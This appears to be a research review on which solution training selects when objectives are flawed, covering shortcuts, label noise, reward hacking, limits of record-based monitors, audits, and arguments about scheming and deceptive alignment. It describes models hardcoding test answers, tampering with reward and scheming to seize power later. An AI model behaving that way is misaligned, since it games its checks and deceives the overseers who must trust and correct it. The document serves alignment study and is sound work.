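Suppose a system with two coordinates alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) when no control is applied, and B is the identity matrix. Every training run starts at (1, 0) and lasts two steps. The minimum-norm controller stops the system when it is at (1, 0) but does nothing at (0, 1). Policy gradient with the step size that Razin and colleagues use reaches a different controller in a single update. This controller also stops the system at (1, 0), but it cancels half of the motion from (0, 1) as well, although no run started there. With runs of 18 steps, it cancels 90 percent of that motion. This happens because the untrained controller let the system move to (0, 1) during training,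 so the gradient included a correction for the motion from there.

If the system never leaves the directions covered by its starting states, this benefit disappears. Razin and colleagues prove that the controller then does nothing in the other directions, and they give a system in which this happens for any choice of starting states. Policy gradient does not in general select the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. The solution it selects depends on what the policy did during training. A language model trained with reinforcement learning also generates its own training data, so the theorems about supervised learning may not predict which solution it selects, but no one has proved a corresponding result for language models.

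### Narrow data, broad change

Supervised fine-tuning leaves open how the model will behave on prompts unlike the training ones. An extreme example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in a narrow domain makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A model trained on risky financial advice could fit its data by giving bad advice only about money or by giving bad advice about everything, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

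In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using schedules that decayed smoothly, restarted or repeatedly cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other questions. On sets of at least 200 questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 4 points out of 100. The larger gaps on sets of 24 questions shrank as the number of questions grew, which suggests that they were mostly noise.

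Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers. The researchers found no schedule that fitted the financial data equally well without the broader decline in alignment. They also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, in which the general solution was easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one.

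The failed search is limited evidence because it covered one model and one dataset, and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Runs with different schedules often had similar loss curves, so they may all have reached nearly the same solution. Using a different optimizer or adding a few examples of good advice on other subjects could have a larger effect than changing the schedule. The runs also did not reach zero loss, so the search compared solutions that fit the data about equally well rather than perfectly.

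The starting model seems to influence where the harm appears. In related experiments, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterward. The fine-tuning data contained none of these questions, so the model's later answers depended partly on how it already represented the questions.

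## What can move training towards the intended solution?

A training algorithm uses inputs, labels or rewards, and starting weights, none of which specifies the rule the designers intended. In the linear example with features of size 1 and 3, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (0.1, 0.3) whichever feature the designers had in mind. If two situations differ only in which of two rules is intended, training selects the same solution in both, so anything that favours the intended rule in one favours the exploit in the other. A remedy therefore needs outside knowledge, such as which examples are exceptions to a shortcut or which rule networks tend to learn first, and it fails when that knowledge is wrong.

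### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about reinforcement learning with an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They consider controllers that adjust training using only the training record, which contains every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. They prove that no such controller can guarantee to make hacks less likely without also making correct answers less likely. The proof compares two possible worlds.

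1. In the first world, the accepted answers in group A are correct and those in group B are hacks. In the second world it is the other way round. Rejected answers are wrong in both.

2. Training starts from the same weights in both worlds and uses the same random choices. If the records agree up to some step, the model gets the same prompt, gives the same answer and earns the same reward, and the controller makes the same adjustment. The records therefore still agree after that step, and so on throughout training.

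3. Success in the first world requires group B to become less likely and group A not to. Success in the second requires the opposite. No update can do both.

A similar comparison shows a limit of monitors. A monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm as often in a world where every accepted answer is correct as in one with hacks. If it labels a particular accepted answer as correct or a hack, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

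These results rule out guarantees that hold in every possible world, including worlds that nobody would take seriously. In a programming task, the second world might be one where recognizing the test cases is the correct solution and writing a working program is the hack. Anyone who understands the task can dismiss that world. A monitor built on that understanding may catch many hacks, but more rewards from the same check would never provide the understanding.

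The theorem also covers the usual KL penalty. Under gradient flow, a model that starts at the reference policy with acceptance p₀ keeps a KL divergence of at most (1 − p₀)/β from that policy, where β is the strength of the penalty. Its probability of hacking can therefore change by at most the square root of half that bound. Starting from 50 percent acceptance, β = 10 limits the change to 16 percentage points, while β = 0.05 gives a bound above 100 points, which is no limit at all. Even a strong penalty limits only the size of the change, so it keeps hacking rare only if the starting model rarely hacks.

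### Losses that favour equal scores

Puli and colleagues assume that the intended feature determines every label. A rule that uses only this feature can give every example the same score, whereas a shortcut raises the scores of ordinary examples and lowers those of the exceptions. The logistic loss does not discourage such differences, because a higher score always lowers it. They therefore designed four losses that fall until an example's score reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. One of them adds λ times the squared score to the logistic loss, and for λ = 0.1 it is lowest at a score of about 1.18.

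They consider inputs with one intended coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and random noise, for which the max-margin classifier can rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. They prove that requiring equal scores on the same inputs selects the intended feature. If there are fewer coordinates than examples, any linear classifier that gives every example the same positive score b puts a weight of b on the intended coordinate and zero on all the others. Equal scores require w·xᵢ = byᵢ for each of the n examples, which gives n equations in fewer than n unknowns. The intended-only weights satisfy them all, and with random noise no other weights do.

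The table shows test accuracy in percent on the worst group, averaged over two runs. The ranges cover the four new losses. "Tuned with groups" means the researchers chose the training settings using labels for the shortcut in the validation data.

| Dataset | Logistic loss, tuned with groups | New losses, tuned with groups | Logistic loss, tuned without | New losses, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
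| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

The improvement is consistent, though each entry is based on only two runs. Ordinary training also depended heavily on its settings. On CelebA, adjusting the learning rate and weight decay changed its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best run had similar losses on ordinary examples and exceptions.

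The theorem does not explain these gains, because the networks had more weights than examples, which allows many different solutions with equal scores. In the earlier linear example with five exceptions to a shortcut, the max-margin solution already gives every training example a score of exactly 1, yet the shortcut supplies 83 percent of an ordinary example's score. Gradient descent from zero on one of the new losses would end at the minimum-norm fit with equal scores, which has the same direction as this solution.

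The assumption about the intended feature can also fail. If that feature always has the right sign but has size 1 on some examples and 3 on others, it cannot give equal scores by itself, so the loss favors using other features to even out the scores. If a grader's errors follow a pattern, the grader's verdict is the feature that determines every label. With more examples than weights, the theorem then guarantees that the model relies on the verdict alone.

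### Removing ordinary examples

A more obvious remedy for a shortcut is to give the examples that break it more weight in the loss. But in a model that can fit every training example, the extra weight loses its effect as the scores grow.

Sagawa and colleagues found that removing ordinary examples works much better. They discarded examples at random until every combination of label and shortcut was as common as the rarest one, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA examples had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network trained with reweighting on the full dataset. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent respectively.

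Unlike reweighting, removing examples changes which ones the max-margin classifier has to fit. In simulated data, keeping the 300 exceptions and only 300 ordinary examples reduces the number of examples that a model using the noisy intended features has to memorize from about 480 to about 96. A model using the shortcut still has to memorize 300.

The linear example with five exceptions shows a benefit and a drawback of balancing the data. Suppose the ordinary photos also have private details of size 10. With 1,000 ordinary photos, a new photo with the shortcut flipped gets a score of −0.65. With only five, the ordinary photos balance the exceptions, the shortcut gets no weight, and the score is +0.09, which has the right sign. But the intended feature supplies only 9 percent of each training score and memorization supplies the rest, so a little noise in a new photo could reverse the answer.

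Balancing requires knowing which examples are exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to find them automatically. They train a first network to learn the shortcut by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it already fits best. They train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its outputs, so learning the shortcut again does little to reduce its loss. They then select a tenth of the data to train a standard network. They give priority to examples with a high loss in the first network, which they treat as likely exceptions, and use the second network's losses to help choose ordinary examples for any remaining places.

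The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The "balanced" tenth uses group labels, and the last column shows last-layer retraining, discussed below.

| Dataset | All data | Random tenth | Balanced tenth | Selected tenth | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 1.8 | 71.7 | 83.4 | 74.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
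| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 77.5 |

Data selection matched or beat most alternatives, but on Waterbirds it lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 percent. On MetaShift, training on the balanced tenth of the data did worse than training on the full dataset, so balancing does not always make up for having less data.

The method depends on a network learning the shortcut first. According to Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, this happens if the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where α is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95 percent agreement, a shortcut 12 percent stronger than the intended feature is learned first. If the intended feature is the stronger one, the first network may learn that instead. The method would then treat examples that the intended rule fits poorly as the exceptions and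 give them priority.

### Trusting what the model learns first

Early stopping relies on the opposite assumption, that the model learns the intended rule first. In the linear example with random label errors, stopping before about time 7.3 would have prevented the memorization. But choosing when to stop usually requires some true labels, as it did in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues developed early-learning regularization to preserve the early answers without choosing a stopping time. For each training example, they keep a running average t of the network's past predicted probabilities. They then add

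λ log(1 − p·t)

to that example's loss, where p contains the current probabilities. This term falls as the current prediction moves closer to a confident earlier one.

Suppose there are two classes, λ = 3, and both p and t give the true class a probability of 0.9. If the label is wrong, the ordinary loss pushes the true class's output down with strength 0.9, but the new term pushes it up with strength 1.2, so the network keeps its answer. If the label is right, the ordinary loss pushes the output up with strength 0.1, and the new term raises this to 1.3, so correctly labelled examples continue to influence training after the network has fitted them.

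On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels randomized, this raised test accuracy from 81.9 to 89.2 percent, and with 80 percent randomized, from 53.8 to 73.9 percent. When the errors depended on the class, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 90.1 percent at a 40 percent error rate. The gain was smaller, from 69.1 to 72.9 percent, on a million clothing photos with labels taken from the surrounding web text, about 38.5 percent of them wrong. None of these tests used a grader that always wrongly accepts the same kind of answer. If the network learned the grader's error early in training, the term would preserve that error as strongly as it preserves correct predictions.

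A shortcut causes the same problem when the intended feature is slower to learn. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network trained on squared error. At first, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times its correlation with the label. When the classes are balanced, a shortcut that agrees with the label in 95 percent of examples therefore contributes more than the intended feature from the first steps if its squared size is at least 12 percent larger.

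Noise makes this worse. Somewhat later, but still early in training, the intended feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on ordinary examples, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut and the intended feature. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the intended feature's, this bound is 0.14, while the target output is 1. The bound assumes that exceptions are very rare. A network stopped at this point relies almost entirely on the shortcut, and longer training might have helped. Instead of stopping there, Yang and colleagues use the early outputs to separate likely exceptions from ordinary examples, then sample the smaller groups more often.

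### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, designers can keep the hidden layers fixed and fit a new last layer on balanced data, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The last layer is a linear model, and on these data the shortcut can help it only to memorize examples. Refitting the last layer this way raised worst-group accuracy in the Dominoes experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues.

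In the 2026 comparison by Fazla and Hashemi, a version called DFR scored 11 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 18 points higher on the coloured digits, though both DFR scores came from earlier papers. In their own runs, DFR gained 11.5 points on UrbanCars-B and only 2 on MetaShift.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the hidden layers do not compute. Early in training on the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, the network had learned almost nothing about the complex feature, so retraining the last layer at that point would have helped little. The hidden layers are most likely to lack the needed feature when the shortcut has no exceptions in the original training data. Designers also have to know about the shortcut to balance the data.

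### Auditing some of the answers

For reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues propose audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit's result rules out the possible worlds that are inconsistent with it. Training also uses the audited hacks to estimate the gradient of p_H, the total probability of hacking, and subtracts λ times this estimate from each update.

That subtraction can also make correct answers less likely, because answers share weights. Moya and colleagues therefore first remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. The remaining correction does not change how fast the acceptance probability is growing at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

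In the three-answer example, the correction makes the hack less likely only if its strength λ is above about 2.2. The correct answer has probability 0.2, the hack 0.3 and the failure 0.5. At these probabilities, ordinary policy gradient raises the correct answer's probability at a rate of 0.032 and the hack's at 0.063. The correction adds 0.028λ to the first rate and subtracts the same amount from the second. At λ = 3, the correct answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.117 and the hack's falls at a rate of 0.022.

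They tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had led almost entirely to hacks. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Average number of audits | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Every accepted answer audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
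| A quarter audited at random | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The simpler correction, with nothing removed, ended about as well, with 98.4 percent correct under full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter audited, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds with full auditing, it was 65.6 percent correct, compared with 85.0 percent for the other version. In this task, the information from the audits mattered more than the geometry of the correction.

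When answers are chosen for audit at random, a small number of audits can represent all the hacks. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting each audited hack four times makes the estimated gradient right on average. The estimate can still be very noisy when hacks are rare. If 1 percent of answers were hacks, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers in a run of 320 would reveal fewer than one hack on average. If the audits cover a fixed set of answers instead, training can move towards hacks outside that set. In a simulated task with a small neural network, hacking remained common when the fixed audits covered only a small share of the hacks.

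The audits also have to be right. In the digit task they always were, because a program could compute the correct answer. Human auditors may accept the same confident mistakes as the original grader. The correction would then treat those mistakes as correct answers and could make them more likely.

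## What do these results do to the argument that training will find the loopholes?

The argument that training will find the loopholes in a flawed objective is enough on its own only if every best-scoring solution exploits them. Often an intended solution ties for the best score, so the argument also needs a premise about which tied solution training selects. The usual premise is that solutions that exploit the loopholes are more numerous or simpler, but the exact results give only limited support to either claim.

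### The argument in premises

1. The objective is flawed, so it sometimes gives a high score to behaviour the designers do not want.
2. The solutions with the best score exploit the flaw.
3. Training reaches a solution with the best score.
4. Therefore the trained system exploits the flaw.

A flawed objective probably has some best-scoring solutions that exploit the flaw, but the conclusion that training will find one follows only if every best-scoring solution exploits it. When every label is correct (case A), a shortcut can at most tie with the intended rule. When some labels are wrong (case B), a model that follows the intended rule elsewhere and memorizes the wrong labels can still tie for the best score.

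A model can't memorize a grader's errors if it sees new answers at every step. If the grader misjudges 5 percent of those answers, the intended rule matches 95 percent of the marks, and only a rule that predicts the errors can match them all. Similarly, if a hack earns more than any honest answer, no intended solution can get the best score. In both cases, the doubtful premise of the argument is that training reaches the best score.

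| Setting | Can an intended solution tie for the best score? | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels and a shortcut | Yes | Implicit bias and the number of exceptions |
| Wrong labels, fixed training set | Yes, by memorizing the errors | Implicit bias and the length of training |
| Wrong labels, new examples at every step | Not if the errors follow a pattern | Whether training gets far enough to learn the pattern |
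| Reinforcement learning, equal rewards | Yes | Starting probabilities and the update rule |
| Reinforcement learning, higher reward for the hack | No | Whether the model tries the hack, and the length of training |

Training often fails to reach the best possible score. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025), many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some of the hacks that would earn them more reward, because they never tried them.

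### Are there more exploit solutions?

The debate about ties has centred on an extreme case called scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer and an honest model can earn the same reward, so reward alone does not determine which training produces.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines a counting argument for expecting schemers. On this argument, an honest model needs a goal close to what training rewards, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

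Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version, because it assumes training is equally likely to select any of the models. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican one. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, which holds that since a model could become a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

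In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on other problems, yet trained networks generalize. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when nothing favours any of them. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

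Linear regression supports their objection to uniform counting. In the cow and camel example, the exact fits satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1. A value of w₁ drawn uniformly between −1,000 and 1,000 would land between 0 and 1 about once in 2,000 draws, but gradient descent from zero always ends at w₁ = 0.5.

Commenters on the essay reply that one should count weight settings instead of functions, because simple functions correspond to many more settings. This count does not predict overfitting, and it fits some of the evidence on volume. But the result depends on how much each setting counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this dependence through Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point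 along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint.

The exact fits in the example with an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of 3 have the same problem. The set of exact fits is fixed, but the share that still gives the right sign when the shortcut flips depends on the standard deviation of the weights. If one draws Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1 and keeps those that fit, the share is 34 percent. It is 48 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and about one in 80,000 with 0.1.

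Carlsmith also points out that training could overcome a very lopsided count. If schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each gradient step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough. But this works only if honest models have some advantage that affects the gradient. If two solutions tie on every training example, the loss doesn't distinguish them, however long training runs. Scheming might be a disadvantage in training, for example because it requires extra reasoning, and Carlsmith considers it plausible that this disadvantage matters.

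The comparison with overfitting has another weakness. A network that only memorizes does badly on held-out examples, but a schemer would do well on them if they resembled the training examples. Deep learning's success on test data is therefore strong evidence that training doesn't produce networks that only memorize, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't produce schemers. A network that relies on a shortcut can also pass these tests.

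Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a separate goal that training could get right or wrong. On their view, models learn heuristics for particular contexts, and a goal is a compact description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, counting goals makes little sense. But two sets of heuristics can still agree on every training input and differ elsewhere, so we would still need to know which set training selects.

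One commenter defends the optimistic side with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a video-game player to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes, so that the shortcut of going right sometimes failed, was enough to make the player follow the coin. But the researchers had to know which feature to vary, and it would be much harder to give a model realistic opportunities to seize power during training.

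### Are exploit solutions simpler?

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect what training selects. It could contribute to reward, because a model that stores a simpler goal has parameters left over to improve its performance. Or it could be an extra criterion that matters even when rewards are equal. Implicit bias is an extra criterion in this sense.

Carlsmith finds the argument based on contribution to reward more compelling. That argument does not apply once a model fits its training data perfectly, because spare parameters cannot improve a perfect score. It could still apply to pretraining, where the loss never reaches zero.

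People also mean different things by "simple". Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that does what the network does from the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Some writers call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability, which makes it true by definition that simple solutions are more likely.

Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than honest models, but that the advantage may be tiny. A capable model must represent concepts such as honesty anyway, so making one of them a goal only requires a pointer connecting it to the model's motivation. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, labels averaging at most 50 bits can tell them apart. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

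Fifty parameters are surely negligible as a contribution to reward, but they might matter if simplicity breaks ties between otherwise equal solutions. If every extra bit halved a solution's probability, 50 extra bits would make it about 10¹⁵ times less likely. But an advantage that decides the outcome in a theoretical limit may have little effect in realistic training. In diagonal networks, for example, a slightly larger shortcut dominated only when the weights started extremely close to zero.

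More fundamentally, the theorems do not measure simplicity in any of these senses. In the example with features of size 1 and 3, one nonzero weight on either feature could fit the data, but gradient descent from zero uses both features. Changing the units can completely change the minimum-norm solution, even though a program would need only one extra line to convert the units. Even the sparse solutions of diagonal networks depend on the sizes of the features.

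A large margin is no better a measure of a goal's simplicity than a small weight norm, because maximizing the margin also amounts to keeping the weight vector short. Closeness to the initial weights is an even worse measure, because a pretrained model might need a much smaller change to act on a complicated idea that already influences its behaviour than to act on a simple idea that does not.

Carlsmith raises a related doubt about strong simplicity arguments. Taken literally, they predict a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were maximizing hydrogen, training would produce a hydrogen maximizer even if every training task involved gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. A preference for simple functions may help a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple. That explanation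 doesn't readily extend to goals, since there is usually no true goal for the network to discover.

### Does the path of training matter?

A central question in Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) is how much the solution depends on the path training takes. If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge to the same kind of solution, so one can predict the result from properties of the solutions, such as simplicity. If it is high, similar runs can reach different solutions, and one has to consider which changes improve performance at each step.

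Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently, which suggests high path dependence. Other networks first memorize arithmetic problems and much later converge to the exact rule, which suggests low path dependence, as does Mingard and colleagues' work on random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deception in both cases, assuming the training objective is complex and the model fully understands it.

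If path dependence is low, Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deceptive models. An honest model's goal must capture the whole objective, while a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out the objective from its knowledge of the world. The deceptive model needs more computation, because it has to reason from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception, arguing that a preference for fast algorithms hurts performance because the smallest networks able to fit their training data often generalize worst. But network size is only an indirect measure of how much computation the learned algorithm needs.

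If training is highly path-dependent, the model first learns rough proxies for the objective. Correcting them takes many steps, each improving performance less than the last. Hubinger argues that turning them into long-term goals is a quick change with a large immediate benefit. Once its goals are long-term, a model that understands its training has a reason to score as well as it can, whatever those goals are.

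The exact results give no reason to expect the same degree of path dependence in every model. Hubinger's low and high path dependence cases both occur even in tiny models. Linear classifiers end in the same direction from every starting point, whereas the feature a deeper diagonal network uses can depend on its starting weights.

The exact results also show that whatever lowers the loss fastest can gain a lasting advantage, as Hubinger's high-path-dependence story requires. But those models are small enough that theorists can calculate how strongly the first gradients push each feature. Hubinger has no such calculation for long-term goals, so the claim that a proxy is a short step from a long-term goal remains a conjecture. Hubinger also doesn't settle how strong the preference is. A modest change to training might overcome a preference of 10 bits, a factor of about a thousand, but overcoming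 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training.

### Does reward become the goal?

A model can find a loophole in the reward without wanting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become a goal. A robot that earns reward for putting trash in a bin gets better at recognizing and collecting trash. If it earns reward only at a goal location that holds the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the location and for reaching red objects, so several rules tie, as in case A.

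Policy gradient does work this way. In the earlier three-answer example, the model had no representation of reward, yet the hack could still take over. Turner's argument therefore gives no reason to expect training to avoid loopholes.

In a later essay, Turner again distinguishes reward optimization, which means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, which means finding unintended ways to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to software tests. Turner accepts that specification gaming is common in leading models but sees little evidence of reward optimization. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its reward, the model changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner acknowledges that a model could also aim for reward without tampering, and that researchers cannot reliably test for this because different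 motives can produce the same behaviour.

Pretraining weakens part of Turner's original argument. Turner had reasoned that a model early in reinforcement learning would have no thoughts about reward, so training would have none to strengthen. But by then language models have already been trained on text about reward, so Turner has withdrawn this argument and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

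Another reason to expect reward-seeking is that it could work across many tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that reward-seekers, schemers and models with a suitable collection of narrow habits can all earn the maximum reward. The kind of model training produces then depends on other influences, such as pretraining and simplicity. They expect narrow habits to do worse as tasks become more varied, because each new kind of task requires a new habit.

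A linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose that it learns T tasks, each with its own feature of size 1, which represents a habit useful only there. All the tasks also share a feature of size 0.3, which represents a motive to get reward. The minimum-norm fit takes

0.09T / (1 + 0.09T)

of each prediction from the shared feature. This is 8 percent for one task, 50 percent for 11 tasks and 90 percent for 100.

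The same calculation favours any motive that works in every task, including a motive to do what the designers intended. If both motives are available, their contributions are proportional to their squared sizes, however many tasks there are. Flaws in the reward change this balance because the intended motive then fails to earn full reward on some tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris note that intended motives could survive if a few unintended habits earned the missing reward. The result would be the intended rule plus exceptions, with habits handling the exceptions instead of memorized labels.

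### From features to goals

Treating a motive as a feature is only an analogy. The theorems describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, so they apply to goals only where different goals would lead to different outputs. Two models with different goals might produce the same outputs on every training input and differ only when some new signal appears, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight.

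A linear regression model trained from zero ignores any signal that never appears in training, because the signal's weight stays at zero. The linear results therefore don't support the idea that training fills in undetermined behaviour with arbitrary goals. In a pretrained network, however, the signal may already influence the outputs. The network's features also share weights, so training on other inputs can change how it responds to the signal, as happens in emergent misalignment.

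Belrose and Pope give a more specific reason for optimism about new signals. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But a cue that is subtle in the text could be a large feature inside the network, and responding to a large feature takes only a small weight.
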